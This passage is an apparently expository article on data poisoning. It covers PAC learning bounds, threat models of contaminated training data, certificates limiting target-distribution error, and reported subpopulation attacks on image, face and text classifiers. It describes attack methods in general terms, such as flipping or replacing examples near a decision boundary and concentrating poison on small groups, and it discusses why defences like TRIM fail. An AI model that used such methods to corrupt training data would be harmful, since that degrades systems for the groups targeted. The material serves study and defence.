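# Data poisoning against a target distribution: certifying a learner's error when part of the training data is corrupted

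## Learning from examples and what a certificate promises

In a data poisoning attack, an adversary alters some of the examples from which a machine-learning system learns, so that the trained system makes mistakes. The adversary may want mistakes everywhere, but often wants them only on one group of people, or on a population that differs from the one that supplied the training data. We therefore distinguish the training distribution D, which is the source of the clean training examples, from the target distribution T, where errors count and where the adversary wants to cause them. A defender would like to compute a certificate, which is a limit that the error on T cannot exceed under any attack of a given size.

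### Labelled examples, classifiers and error

A labelled example is a pair (x, y) of an input, such as the text of an e-mail, and its correct label, such as 1 for spam and 0 for anything else. A classifier is a function h that gives a label to every possible input. A learner is an algorithm that takes a list of labelled examples and returns a classifier.

In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David illustrate the task with a spam filter. Their first, naive solution memorises every message the user has marked as spam. It makes no mistakes on those messages but has no basis for classifying new ones. To help the learner generalise to new messages, the designer restricts it to a hypothesis class, a fixed family of candidate classifiers. The class might contain every rule that adds up weights for certain words and compares the total with a threshold, or every neural network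 with a given architecture.

The error of a classifier under D is the probability that it is wrong on a random example from D:

err_D(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from D.

The target error, err_T(h), has the same definition with T in place of D. The empirical error is the share of examples in a sample that h misclassifies. Error depends on both the classifier and the distribution, so a spam filter with an error of 1% under D can have an error of 10% under T without any attack, if the messages it misclassifies are ten times as common in T.

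### Why a clean random sample is enough

The standard account of learning from clean data is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Under the criterion stated in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015), the learner must return a classifier with error at most ε, with probability at least 1−δ, for every data distribution and whichever labelling rule in the class is correct. The criterion allows a failure probability of δ because a random sample can be unrepresentative, and an error of ε because a finite sample cannot determine every detail of the labelling rule.

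A short calculation shows why this is possible at all. Suppose that some classifier in the class makes no error on clean data, and let the learner return any classifier that fits all n training examples. A classifier whose true error exceeds ε fits one random example with probability below 1−ε, and fits all n of them with probability below (1−ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). With ε = 0.01 and n = 1,000, that is about one chance in 22,000. If the class holds N classifiers, the probability that any bad one survives is at most N·e^(−εn), and this falls to δ once

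n = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For a million classifiers, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 1,700 examples are enough. The number of examples needed depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so a learner can choose among many classifiers using a modest sample.

The calculation assumes that the examples are independent draws from D and that the error is measured under the same D. Poisoning violates the first assumption, because the altered examples come from the adversary, and a separate target distribution violates the second.

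Most classes of practical interest are infinite, so ln N is useless for them. Learnability depends instead on how many different labellings the class can produce on a finite set of points. The VC dimension d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. PAC learning is possible exactly when d is finite. For example, take classifiers on the line with one cut-off c, which assign 1 to every x at or above c and 0 to every x below it. They can give a single point either label, but with two points, no cut-off gives 1 to the left point and 0 to the right one, so d = 1. On ten distinct points, this class produces only 11 of the 1,024 conceivable labellings, which makes it easy to learn. Intervals, which assign 1 between two end points and 0 outside, have d = 2 because they can label any two points in every way but cannot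 give 1, 0, 1 to three points in a row.

Hanneke also quotes an explicit bound, due in this form to Blumer and co-authors in 1989, for clean samples of size n. With probability at least 1−δ, every classifier in the class that fits the whole sample has error at most

(2/n) · (d·log₂(2en/d) + log₂(2/δ)).

For the cut-off class, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 3.5%. With 10,000 examples it is about 0.4%.

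The discussion so far assumes the realizable setting, in which some classifier in the class has zero error. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, point out that under poisoning this assumption applies to D before any attack; the corrupted sample may well be inconsistent with every classifier in the class. The agnostic setting drops the assumption. Labels may be noisy, or the true rule may lie outside the class, as when a detailed medical scan determines the diagnosis but by a rule too intricate for any classifier in the class. The learner can then aim only for an error within ε of the lowest error in the class.

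A proof that choosing the classifier with the lowest empirical error works usually shows that the sample is representative, meaning that every classifier in the class has an empirical error within some small ε of its true error. The chosen classifier's true error is then at most 2ε above that of the best classifier in the class, because the chosen classifier's empirical error can be up to ε too low and the best classifier's up to ε too high.

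Agnostic learning needs more data than realizable learning. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives the sample sizes now known to be optimal up to constant factors: (d + ln(1/δ))/ε in the realizable setting and (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic one. At ε = 0.01 the second is a hundred times the first. The agnostic setting needs more examples because the learner may have to tell an error of 10% from one of 11%, a difference that random fluctuation can hide in a small sample, whereas in the realizable setting a single mistake rules a classifier out.

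### Testing one classifier on fresh examples

A defender who already holds a finished classifier has an easier problem than the learner had, because there is no class to search. It is enough to try the classifier on m fresh labelled examples and count the mistakes. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the count can mislead. The probability that the empirical error falls short of the true error by t or more is at most exp(−2mt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the form that certificates use: with probability at least 1−δ,

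true error ≤ empirical error + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

At δ = 0.05 the margin is about 12 percentage points for 100 examples, 3.9 for 1,000 and 1.2 for 10,000. Halving it takes four times as many examples. The margin does not depend on the VC dimension, so it is the same for a one-parameter rule and a very large neural network.

The inequality is one-sided, which is enough for a defender who worries only that the test understates the true error. Bounding deviations in both directions puts a factor of 2 in front of the exponential. Ben-David and colleagues use this two-sided version, 2·exp(−2n·gap²), to bound the chance that a learner picks the worse of two classifiers.

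The inequality requires that the m examples be independent draws from the distribution on which the error is being bounded, and that the classifier not depend on them. The classifier may depend on anything else, including training data of any quality. Testing the memorising filter on its own training messages breaks this condition, and its error there is zero even though its error on new messages could be anything. An adversary can also break the condition by reading the m examples before choosing how to corrupt the training data, then steering the classifier towards rules that do well on those examples and badly elsewhere.

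A milder breach occurs when a defender tests several classifiers on the same examples and keeps the best. If the k candidates were fixed beforehand, replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(k/δ) makes the bound valid again. For 100 candidates and 1,000 examples, the margin grows from 3.9 to about 6.2 percentage points.

### Soundness and tightness

A certificate is sound if it understates the error with probability at most δ. With δ = 0.05, a defender accepts that up to one in twenty draws of the test examples may give a bound that is too low. A useful certificate must also be tight, or at least tight enough to rule out some error rates, because "the error is at most 100%" is always sound but tells the defender nothing.

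Poisoning is hard to defend against because the number of possible attacks is practically unlimited, and a defence that withstands every attack tried so far may fail against the next. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) therefore looked for an upper bound on the test loss over all attacks that add a given proportion of points to the clean data. The loss is a non-negative penalty that grows as a prediction gets worse. Their defender discards outliers, then picks the model with the lowest loss on the remaining data.

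The trained model's loss on the clean data cannot exceed its loss on the clean and poisoned data together, because the poisoned points only add to the total. The trained model minimises that total, so its total is no larger than that of any other model θ. Each poisoned point adds at most the highest loss that θ could have on a point that passes the outlier filter. No attack can therefore raise the trained model's average loss on the clean data above the average loss of θ on the clean data plus that highest loss multiplied by the proportion of poison.

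The result is a bound on training loss. It applies only approximately to test loss, and only if the clean sample is large enough for the two losses to be close and discarding outliers among the clean points makes little difference to the model. The calculation also requires the clean data, so it is more useful for examining a defence in advance than for rating a model whose training data are already suspect.

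To see how tight the bound was, Steinhardt and colleagues compared it with an attack built by the same algorithm. In distinguishing handwritten ones from sevens, with poison equal to 30% of the clean data, none of their attacks raised the test error above 4%, and the certified limit was 7%. The bound was therefore close to the error an attacker was shown to cause.

Those figures hold for a filter that knows the true centre of each class. When the filter had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, an attack drove the error on the same task to 40%. A certificate is sound only under its assumptions, so this attack does not refute the 7% certificate, which assumed known centres. But applying that certificate to the more realistic filter would have badly understated the error.

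It also matters which object a bound describes. Write S for the clean training data, S′ for a corrupted version and L(S′) for the classifier that the learner returns. A bound on the one model in hand has the form

err_T(h) ≤ u,

where h is the classifier that training actually produced. A bound over all attacks has the form

err_T(L(S′)) ≤ u for every S′ that the adversary could have made from S.

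Hoeffding's inequality gives the first kind. The test works whatever the adversary did to the training data, provided the adversary could not alter the fresh examples, and it needs no estimate of how much training data was altered. But u may turn out to be 40%, and a good result for today's model does not guarantee a good result for the next one trained on data from the same source. The second kind limits the damage in advance, which requires a stated budget and an analysis of the learner. Gao and colleagues define robustness to poisoning as a property of the learner because the learner normally returns a different classifier when the data change.

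They also certify single predictions by giving, with each predicted label, the number of training examples an adversary would have to alter to change that label. This number must be valid whether or not the label is correct, so it measures the prediction's stability and does not by itself limit the error.

### A classifier with one cut-off

The cut-off class is simple enough for exact calculation, so it is the running example from here on. Under D, the input x is uniform between 0 and 1, and the correct label is 1 exactly when x is at or above 0.55. Under T, the correct labels follow the same rule, but x is uniform between 0.5 and 0.6. T therefore covers only a narrow band around the true cut-off, where the difficult cases lie. The setting is realizable, because the classifier with c = 0.55 makes no error under either distribution.

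A classifier with cut-off c is wrong exactly on the inputs between c and 0.55. Its error under D is the length of that interval, |c − 0.55|. Its error under T is the share of the band that the interval covers, which is 10·|c − 0.55| when c is in the band. If c is outside the band, its error under T is one half, because the classifier gives the same label to every input from T.

| Cut-off c | Error under D | Error under T |
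|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.54 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.52 | 3% | 30% |
| 0.50 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.30 | 25% | 50% |

With clean data, the tenfold magnification does little harm. With probability at least 95%, 1,000 clean examples from D include one within 0.0037 of the true cut-off on each side. Every cut-off that fits the sample lies between those two examples, so its error is at most 0.37% under D and 3.7% under T. For the same sample, the general bound for d = 1 gave 3.5% under D, which implies a limit of about 35% under T. Both limits are valid, but the general one is almost ten times as loose here because it has to hold for every distribution and every class with the same VC dimension.

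## The threat model: a budget, a corrupted sample and a target distribution

In the cut-off example, an adversary can exploit the tenfold magnification of errors under T by concentrating on the few training examples near the true cut-off. The harm depends on what the adversary knows, what it may change, and how much.

### The game

The training distribution D, the target distribution T, the learner L and the contamination rate η stay fixed throughout. The contamination rate is the largest fraction of the data sample that the adversary may alter. The game has four moves.

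1. The clean sample S consists of n independent labelled examples from D.
2. The adversary inspects S and replaces at most ηn of its examples with arbitrary labelled examples. The result is S′.
3. The learner, which never sees S, trains on S′ and returns the classifier L(S′).
4. The adversary's score is the target error, err_T(L(S′)).

Write B(S) for the set of all samples of size n that differ from S in at most ηn examples. The quantity to bound is

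W(S) = max err_T(L(S′)), over all S′ in B(S).

In the cut-off example with n = 1,000 and η = 1%, the adversary may alter ten examples. Suppose the learner picks the cut-off with the fewest training mistakes, taking the middle of the range if several tie. On clean data its target error averages about 0.5%. If the adversary relabels the ten examples just above 0.55 from 1 to 0, a cut-off near 0.56 fits the whole sample, and the target error rises to about 10%. W(S) is at least that large, and other attacks within the budget may raise the error further.

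The defender has only the corrupted sample S′, but the clean sample S must lie in B(S′), so the defender can reason about every clean sample that could have produced S′. Bounding W(S) is harder, because another corrupted version of S may differ from S′ in as many as 2ηn examples.

Published definitions cover parts of this game, but the whole game does not seem to have a standard definition. The nearest match is in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026). Its learner receives a corrupted labelled sample and independently draws a reference sample of unlabelled examples, but both samples relate to D, and error is also measured under D. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) uses a separate test distribution, the worst one within a set distance of D, but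 the learner has no sample from it. Adding a target sample of m examples from one particular T gives the two-sample model.

Li and colleagues propose two sanity checks for any model that combines contamination with a change of distribution. The model should reduce to ordinary learning from contaminated data when the distribution does not change, and to ordinary learning under a change of distribution when there is no contamination. They report that many earlier models fail at least one check. The game above passes both, since it reduces to the first setting when T = D and to the second when η = 0.

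### From malicious noise to heavy contamination

The oldest of these models is malicious noise, which Valiant proposed in 1985 and Kearns and Li analysed in 1993 (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*). For each example separately, the adversary may, with probability η, replace it with any input and label. The replacement may also depend on earlier examples and replacements (Diochnos, 2026, *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*). If the replacements come from one fixed distribution A, the learner in effect samples from the mixture (1−η)D + ηA.

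Under malicious noise the adversary cannot choose which clean examples disappear, so with η = 1%, about 99% of the clean examples near the true cut-off survive. Under nasty noise, which Bshouty and co-authors introduced in 2002, the adversary sees the entire clean sample and then picks which examples to corrupt. The number it may corrupt follows a binomial distribution with mean ηn, so with n = 1,000 and η = 1% it is usually between 4 and 16. Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, use a fixed ceiling of ηn instead and call the model bounded contamination, which is the game above with T = D.

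The extra freedom raises the lowest error that a learner can guarantee with a deterministic classifier from η/(1−η) to 2η. Blanc and colleagues show that it makes learning essentially no harder computationally when the learner must succeed under every distribution. An efficient learner for malicious noise can be converted into an efficient one for nasty noise at the same noise rate, with an error higher by about η. If the learner needs to succeed under only one fixed distribution, the noise rates that efficient learners can tolerate in the two models can differ by an arbitrarily large factor, under a standard cryptographic assumption. With unlimited computation, a learner can achieve an error of order η in either model by choosing the classifier that agrees with the most data, provided the VC dimension is finite.

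According to Diochnos, a poisoner has a budget in advance and chooses which examples to target, whereas under noise, chance determines which examples can be tampered with. By this distinction, nasty noise is closer to poisoning than to noise.

Weaker adversaries can change only the labels. If they can choose which labels to change, the result is agnostic noise (*Popular decision tree algorithms are provably noise tolerant*, 2022). The example above was such an attack, with ten wrong labels filling a strip that holds 1% of D and 10% of T. If the examples are picked at random, the adversary can no longer fill a strip, and every region keeps about 99% correct labels. Diochnos calls this malicious classification noise and shows that learning remains possible at rates arbitrarily close to one half. If the adversary can also change the inputs, no learner can guarantee an error below ε once η reaches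 ε/(1+ε), which is about 9% for ε = 10%.

Scraped data may contain more bad examples than good ones. Bounded contamination is then no use as a model, because a guarantee of 2η is vacuous once η reaches one half. Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues therefore define heavy additive contamination. The adversary inspects a clean sample of m examples and adds arbitrary others until there are M in total, with M/m at most Q. If Q = 3, the adversary can add 2,000 examples to 1,000 clean ones. The adversary cannot remove clean examples, because allowing arbitrary removals would create a different problem, learning from truncated data.

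In this model, the learner must achieve an error on the clean distribution of at most

Q · opt + ε,

where opt is the smallest share of mistakes that any classifier in the class makes on the whole contaminated sample. Multiplying by Q counts those mistakes per clean example. If the best classifier misclassifies 300 of the 3,000 examples, opt is 10% and the guarantee is 30%. If it misclassifies 1,000, the guarantee is 100% and therefore worthless. The definition is useful only when one classifier fits most of the data, poison included. Still, Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues prove that no learner for a non-trivial class can guarantee less than half of Q · opt, even if some classifier in the class makes no error on clean data.

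| Model | Who picks the examples | What may change | How much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious classification noise | Chance | Labels | Each example with probability η |
| Malicious noise | Chance | Inputs and labels | Each example with probability η |
| Agnostic noise | Adversary | Labels | At most ηn examples |
| Nasty noise | Adversary | Inputs and labels | A binomial number, ηn on average |
| Bounded contamination | Adversary | Inputs and labels | At most ηn examples |
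| Heavy additive contamination | No clean example changes | New examples join the sample | Up to (Q−1)m additions |

### Additions, replacements and correct labels

Budgets for adding points and for replacing them are easy to confuse. Steinhardt and colleagues, whose adversary only adds points, measure the poison relative to the clean data, so their 30% budget is 23% of the training set. An adversary who replaces 23% of a clean sample inserts the same share of poison but is stronger, because they also delete clean examples.

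Other models limit how much the adversary can change each example. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) considers both an adversary who edits some examples within set limits on their features and labels, and one who replaces examples with unrelated ones. A certificate for limited edits suits data from a sensor with a known tolerance, but it gives no protection against someone who can upload whole records.

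Many attacks need wrong labels. *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (2017) points out that the argument that PAC learning is impossible under malicious noise relies heavily on them. That argument therefore does not carry over to an adversary who must label every example correctly. Suppose the setting is realizable, the learner fits every training example, and the adversary can only add correctly labelled examples. Any classifier that fits the enlarged sample also fits S, so an error bound that holds for every classifier that fits S still applies. In the cut-off example, the target error stays below 3.7% with probability 95%, however many examples the adversary adds.

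The proof fails if the adversary can remove examples. With a budget of ten, the adversary can replace the ten clean examples just above 0.55 with ten correctly labelled ones elsewhere. The gap between the true cut-off and the next example above it then grows from about 0.001 to 0.011 on average, and a learner that fits every example can be wrong on about 11% of T. Every label in the corrupted sample is correct, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack.

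### What the adversary knows

Security analyses usually assume a well-informed adversary, because a certificate that holds against one also holds against an adversary who knows less. In *Contrastive Learning with Nasty Noise* (2025), the adversary knows the learning algorithm, the correct classifier, D and the whole clean sample. The adversary in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* also knows the model's parameter values at every step of training. The maximum in W(S) likewise corresponds to an adversary who knows T and can find the best attack, so keeping T secret may hinder a real attacker but does not lower W(S).

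At the other extreme, an adversary may have to commit to a strategy before seeing S. According to *Popular decision tree algorithms are provably noise tolerant*, this amounts to drawing a clean sample from a distribution whose total variation distance from D is at most η, meaning that no event's probability changes by more than η. Gligić and Farahi (2026) study this kind of contamination in *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples*, where they compare a clean reference sample with a pooled sample from a mixture of a wanted distribution and an unknown contaminant. This model describes careless scraping better than a deliberate attack, because the contaminant does not depend on the particular examples in the sample.

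Many learners also make random choices during training. Write r for these choices. Against an adversary who does not know them, the quantity to bound is

max over S′ of the average over r of err_T(L(S′, r)).

Against an adversary who does, it is

the average over r of the max over S′ of err_T(L(S′, r)),

which is at least as large. Suppose a learner splits 1,000 examples into ten fixed blocks and trains on one block at random. An adversary with ten corruptions who does not know which block it will be can corrupt one example in a hundred of the training data on average. An adversary who knows can put all ten in that block and corrupt one in ten.

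The original malicious noise model allows an adversary who knows the full state of the learner. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) assumes a less informed adversary, who fixes the wrong labels before the learner randomly draws the auxiliary models it uses to select its training data. Its threat model excludes an adversary who can read those models.

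The target sample needs separate protection, because Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies if the adversary could read that sample before choosing S′. A defender can prevent this by collecting the target sample after the data sample is final, or by keeping it secret until then. Setting aside part of the data sample is not enough, even if T = D, because the adversary may have altered that part too. Blanc and colleagues also point out that, under nasty noise, classifiers trained on one part of the data need not be independent of the part held out for testing, because the adversary saw all the data before choosing the corruptions.

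### Attacks by target

An attack with T = D is indiscriminate, meaning that the adversary wants as many mistakes as possible on the population that supplied the data. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) observes that malicious noise covers only this goal. Work on neural networks often replaces the distribution with a finite set of test examples. In *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), for instance, the adversary maximises the average loss over a chosen dataset. That dataset need not come from D, so the same calculation can be used for other targets.

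In a subpopulation attack, T is D restricted to one group. If the group makes up a fraction p of D, then

err_D = p · err_T + (1−p) · (error on everyone else).

With p = 2%, an error of 50% on the group adds only one percentage point to the overall error, so a defender who monitors the overall error may overlook the attack. The band in the cut-off example is a group of this kind, with p = 10%. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (2021) describes a construction in which the adversary makes two different clean distributions look identical to the learner. The learner then picks one of two classifiers. Its overall error is η/2 either way, so a defender can't use that error to detect the wrong choice, which treats the two groups less equally.

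T may also be a different population, such as patients at another hospital. *On the Effectiveness of Poisoning against Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* gives an upper bound on the effect of added poison, assuming that training and test data share a distribution. For classifiers flexible enough to fit all the poisoned data, the loss of accuracy is proportional to the amount of poison. In unsupervised domain adaptation, a learner combines labelled data from one population with unlabelled data from the target population. *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* found in experiments that poison in the labelled data caused the methods of the time to fail dramatically on the target population.

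The narrowest target is a single test point. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a business that plants fake likes and comments on a social network so that its content reaches particular users. In Gao and colleagues' model, the adversary knows the test point but the learner does not. When the point is drawn at random from D, the adversary can choose a different S′ for each draw, whereas an indiscriminate adversary must use one S′ for all of them. In the cut-off example, changing ten labels can raise the cut-off to 0.56 or lower it to 0.54, but not both, so an indiscriminate adversary causes errors on about 1% of D. An adversary who sees the test point first can choose which way to move the cut-off, so about 2% of D is vulnerable.

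The threat model excludes backdoor attacks, in which the adversary also adds a trigger to the test input, because the target distribution T would no longer be fixed.

### Targets the data never cover, and harm without an attack

The definition allows T to lie where D has no examples. Suppose D is uniform on the inputs from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.7 to 1, while T is still uniform between 0.5 and 0.6 and the true cut-off is still 0.55. Every cut-off between 0.4 and 0.7 fits every possible clean sample. The learner that picks the middle of this range gets close to 0.55, so its target error is near zero. If the adversary replaces one example with the input 0.54 and its correct label, 0, the middle of the range moves to 0.62 and the target error rises to 50%. One example is enough however large the sample is, so only a budget of less than one example rules out the attack.

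A learner that always takes the lowest cut-off that fits would have a target error of 50% here even without an attack. The clean data contain no information about where between 0.4 and 0.7 the cut-off lies, so the target error depends only on the learner's default. More data from D would not help either learner.

A high target error is therefore not by itself evidence of poisoning. Li and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model may do badly on a test distribution: the finite sample is unrepresentative, the test distribution differs from D, or someone has contaminated the training data. To isolate the last of these, define the harm due to poisoning as the excess over the error at η = 0:

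excess(S) = W(S) − err_T(L(S)).

When η = 0, B(S) contains only S and the excess is zero. The excess is never negative, because the adversary can leave S unchanged.

Suppose D is again uniform between 0 and 1 with a cut-off at 0.55, but labels in the target population follow a cut-off at 0.57. Without any attack, a learner with perfect knowledge of D would choose 0.55 and be wrong on 20% of T. If the adversary moves the cut-off to 0.54, the target error rises to 30%, of which poisoning accounts for 10 percentage points. Moving the cut-off to 0.56 would instead lower the target error to 10%, so an adversary who is mistaken about T may help the defender.

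If the learner makes random choices, both terms must be averaged over those choices. *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* includes examples of clean data distributions on which adaptation is equally likely to succeed or fail, so a single bad run on them can't show whether there was an attack.

A defender usually cannot compute the excess because it depends on the clean sample. Testing on labelled examples from T measures only the total error. An upper limit on W(S) also limits the excess, since err_T(L(S)) is at least zero. A limit on the excess alone would do little to protect the target population if the learner was already wrong on half of it before the attack.

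## How much target error a small corruption can force

Poisoning makes some target error unavoidable for any learner, because the adversary can make two different labelling rules produce the same data. This error depends on how much two rules that almost agree on D can disagree on T. Published theorems give the limit for T = D. The limits given here for a separate target distribution follow from short derivations using the same ideas. They assume the realizable setting and an adversary who may replace up to ηn examples.

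### Two rules that produce the same data

For two classifiers g and h in the class, let dis_D(g, h) be the probability that they label a random input from D differently, and let dis_T(g, h) be the same probability under T. Either classifier could be the true rule, which gives the correct labels under both D and T.

Suppose dis_D(g, h) is just below 2η. For every clean example on which g and h disagree, the adversary chooses the label by tossing a fair coin. This changes about half of these labels, or just under ηn, so in a large sample the attack almost always stays within the budget. The corrupted sample then has the same distribution whether g or h is the true rule, because the only labels that depended on which rule was true are now random.

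The learner therefore behaves in the same way under both rules. Wherever g and h disagree, any prediction is wrong under one of them. The learner's expected target error if g is true and its expected target error if h is true must add up to at least dis_T(g, h), so at least one of them is no smaller than

½ · dis_T(g, h).

More data or more computing power would not help the learner, and neither would knowing D, T and η.

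For the upper limit, let the learner choose the classifier in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the corrupted sample S′.

1. The true rule makes no mistakes on the clean sample S, so it makes at most ηn on S′. The chosen classifier makes no more than that.
2. The adversary replaced at most ηn clean examples. Even if the chosen classifier is wrong on all of them, it makes at most 2ηn mistakes on S.
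3. If n is large relative to the VC dimension, the share of mistakes on S is within a small ε of the error under D. The chosen classifier therefore disagrees with the true rule on at most 2η + ε of D.
4. Its target error is at most the largest disagreement under T that this allows.

Let M(q) be the largest value of dis_T(g, h) over all pairs g, h in the class with dis_D(g, h) ≤ q. If we ignore ε, no learner can guarantee an expected target error below ½ · M(2η), and a learner that picks the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on the training data guarantees a target error of at most M(2η).

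### The published limit for T = D

When T = D, M(2η) is at most 2η, so for a rich enough class the two limits are η and 2η. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) credits the published limit of 2η to Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, who introduced nasty noise. In their argument, g and h disagree on only one input, which has probability 2η under D. A deterministic classifier always gives that input the same label, so its error is 2η if the label is wrong. Under at least one of the two rules, the learner chooses the wrong label at least half the time. Its average error may still be as low as η, but no guarantee below 2η can hold with 95% confidence.

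A randomised classifier can lower this worst-case error. If it labels the doubtful input 1 with probability 1/2, its error is η under either rule. Blanc proves that the best guarantee for randomised classifiers is 1.5η if one learner must work for every D, and η if the learner knows D or has a clean unlabelled sample from it. Klivans and colleagues also use a randomised classifier with their reference sample.

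The coin-toss attack changes only labels. Against an adversary limited to labels, Blanc achieves error η even when the learner does not know D, so the extra η/2 comes from letting the adversary change inputs too. The improvement requires classifiers outside the original class, built from majority votes among its members. It also holds for deterministic classifiers if no single input is common. Blanc's theorems are about error under D, so they do not close the gap between ½ · M(2η) and M(2η) for other targets.

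### How a small share of D becomes a large share of T

Suppose that no event is more than C times as likely under T as under D. Then two classifiers that disagree on 2η of D can disagree on at most 2ηC of T, and the target error of the learner with the fewest mistakes is at most

2ηC,

plus C times the sampling error ε. If T has examples where D has none, as in the earlier example with a gap around the true cut-off, no finite C exists and the bound says nothing.

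When T is D restricted to a group of share p, every event within the group is 1/p times as likely under T, so C = 1/p and the bound is

2η/p.

The adversary can spend the whole budget on the group, which corrupts a share η/p of its examples, and the usual factor of two then applies within the group. With η = 0.5%:

| Group's share of D | Upper limit on target error | Unavoidable for a flexible class |
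|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 5% | 20% | 10% |
| 2% | 50% | 25% |
| 1% | 100% | 50% |

A budget that raises overall error by at most one percentage point therefore allows an increase of 20 points on a group of 5%, and the bound guarantees nothing for a group of 1%. The adversary can replace half of the smallest group's labels with wrong ones, which leaves no information in the training data about which labels are right. The values in the last column hold if the class contains two classifiers that disagree on a suitable part of the group and nowhere else.

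Small groups also need more data, because C multiplies ε. If sampling error is 0.1% of D, it can add as much as 2 percentage points to the target error for a group that makes up 5% of D, and as much as 10 points for a group that makes up 1%.

### The cut-off example under attack

In the cut-off example, T is uniform on a band that makes up 10% of D, so C = 10, and a contamination rate of 1% allows a target error of up to 20%. The attack described earlier, which relabels the ten examples just above 0.55, causes an error of only about 10%.

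The same budget can force nearly twice as much target error. With n = 1,000, the adversary leaves the nine clean examples just above 0.55 unchanged and relabels the next ten from 1 to 0. The true cut-off then makes ten mistakes, while a cut-off just above these nineteen examples makes nine. A learner that minimizes training mistakes therefore picks a cut-off of about 0.5695, and its target error averages 19.5%. In some samples the nineteen examples are more spread out and the error exceeds 20% by a few points, which the sampling error ε allows for.

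A learner that knows η can do better here. It can find every cut-off that makes at most ηn mistakes on S′ and return the midpoint between the lowest and the highest. The true cut-off is one of these candidates, and both extremes are within about 2η of it, so the midpoint is within about η. The target error is then at most about 10%, which matches the lower limit. This works because D is uniform and the classifiers lie along a line.

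The density ratio can also exaggerate the danger. Suppose T were uniform between 0.8 and 0.9 instead, with the true cut-off still at 0.55. C would still be 10 and the bound still 20%, because M covers every pair of cut-offs, including those inside the new band. But an attack with η = 1% moves the learned cut-off by only about 0.02, so it cannot cause any error on this target. To do that, it would have to make the learner misclassify everything between 0.55 and 0.8 as well. A group's size limits the possible harm, but the actual harm also depends on whether a classifier in the class can misclassify the group without misclassifying much else.

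### Attacks on groups in real data

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) showed that neural networks can often do this. The adversary cannot see the training data but has a separate sample from the same distribution. It can only add examples, and it adds members of one group with a wrong label. The researchers defined groups by recorded features, such as age and race, or by automatically clustering similar inputs. They measured the harm on members of the group that neither the learner nor the adversary had seen.

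The next table gives the increase in error, in percentage points, on the automatically formed group that was hit hardest. All three networks started from a pretrained model and then had every layer retrained.

| Task | Clean training examples | Size of worst-hit group | Poison half the group's size | Equal to it | Twice it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten kinds of object | 25,000 | about 144 | 43 | 74 | 74 |
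| UTKFace, gender from photographs | 7,000 | about 29 | 29 | 50 | 46 |
| IMDB, favourable or unfavourable film reviews | 12,500 | about 129 | 5 | 20 | 51 |

When the number of poisoned examples equaled the size of the targeted group, they amounted to 0.6% of the clean data for CIFAR-10, 0.4% for UTKFace and 1% for IMDB. For the CIFAR-10 attack, the paper's introduction gives the number of added examples as 126, slightly below the average group size in its results. In the attacks on the five worst-hit groups, average error outside the targeted group rose by only 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10, 2.9 for UTKFace and 0.5 for IMDB.

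When the amount of poison equals the group's size, half of the group's labels are wrong, and at that point the derivation allows the adversary to reduce the learner to guessing. A learner that took a majority vote within each group would withstand any less poison than this but fail completely with more. The networks responded more gradually. CIFAR-10 errors rose sharply when only a third of the group's labels were wrong, but no group's accuracy fell to zero even when two thirds were wrong.

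These figures are for the worst-hit groups, which the researchers identified after testing many. An adversary who had to choose a group in advance would probably cause a smaller increase. On CIFAR-10, the average increase over the ten worst-hit groups was 52 points rather than 74. When the adversary did not know the model under attack and formed the groups with a different network, the largest increase on CIFAR-10 was about 17 points.

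Groups defined by recorded features were usually harder to attack, but the harm could still be serious. On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, poisoned data twice the size of the group reduced accuracy for Black women with a high-school education from 91.4% to 76.7%.

Existing defences gave uneven protection. TRIM repeatedly discards the examples that the model fits worst. On UTKFace it eliminated a 48-point increase in error for one group, but for another group the increase grew from 24 points to 26. If the model already fits the poisoned examples within a group, the correctly labelled examples fit worst, so TRIM discards them. Another defence found every poisoned example in one test, but it also discarded clean ones, removing 26% of the training set in all, and the harm to the group fell only from 22 points to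 19.

### Why some groups are harder to attack

In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) looked for the properties that make a group vulnerable. They used linear classifiers and stronger attacks that optimise the poisoned examples instead of only flipping labels. They measured difficulty by the smallest amount of poison, as a share of the clean data, that made the classifier wrong on half the group.

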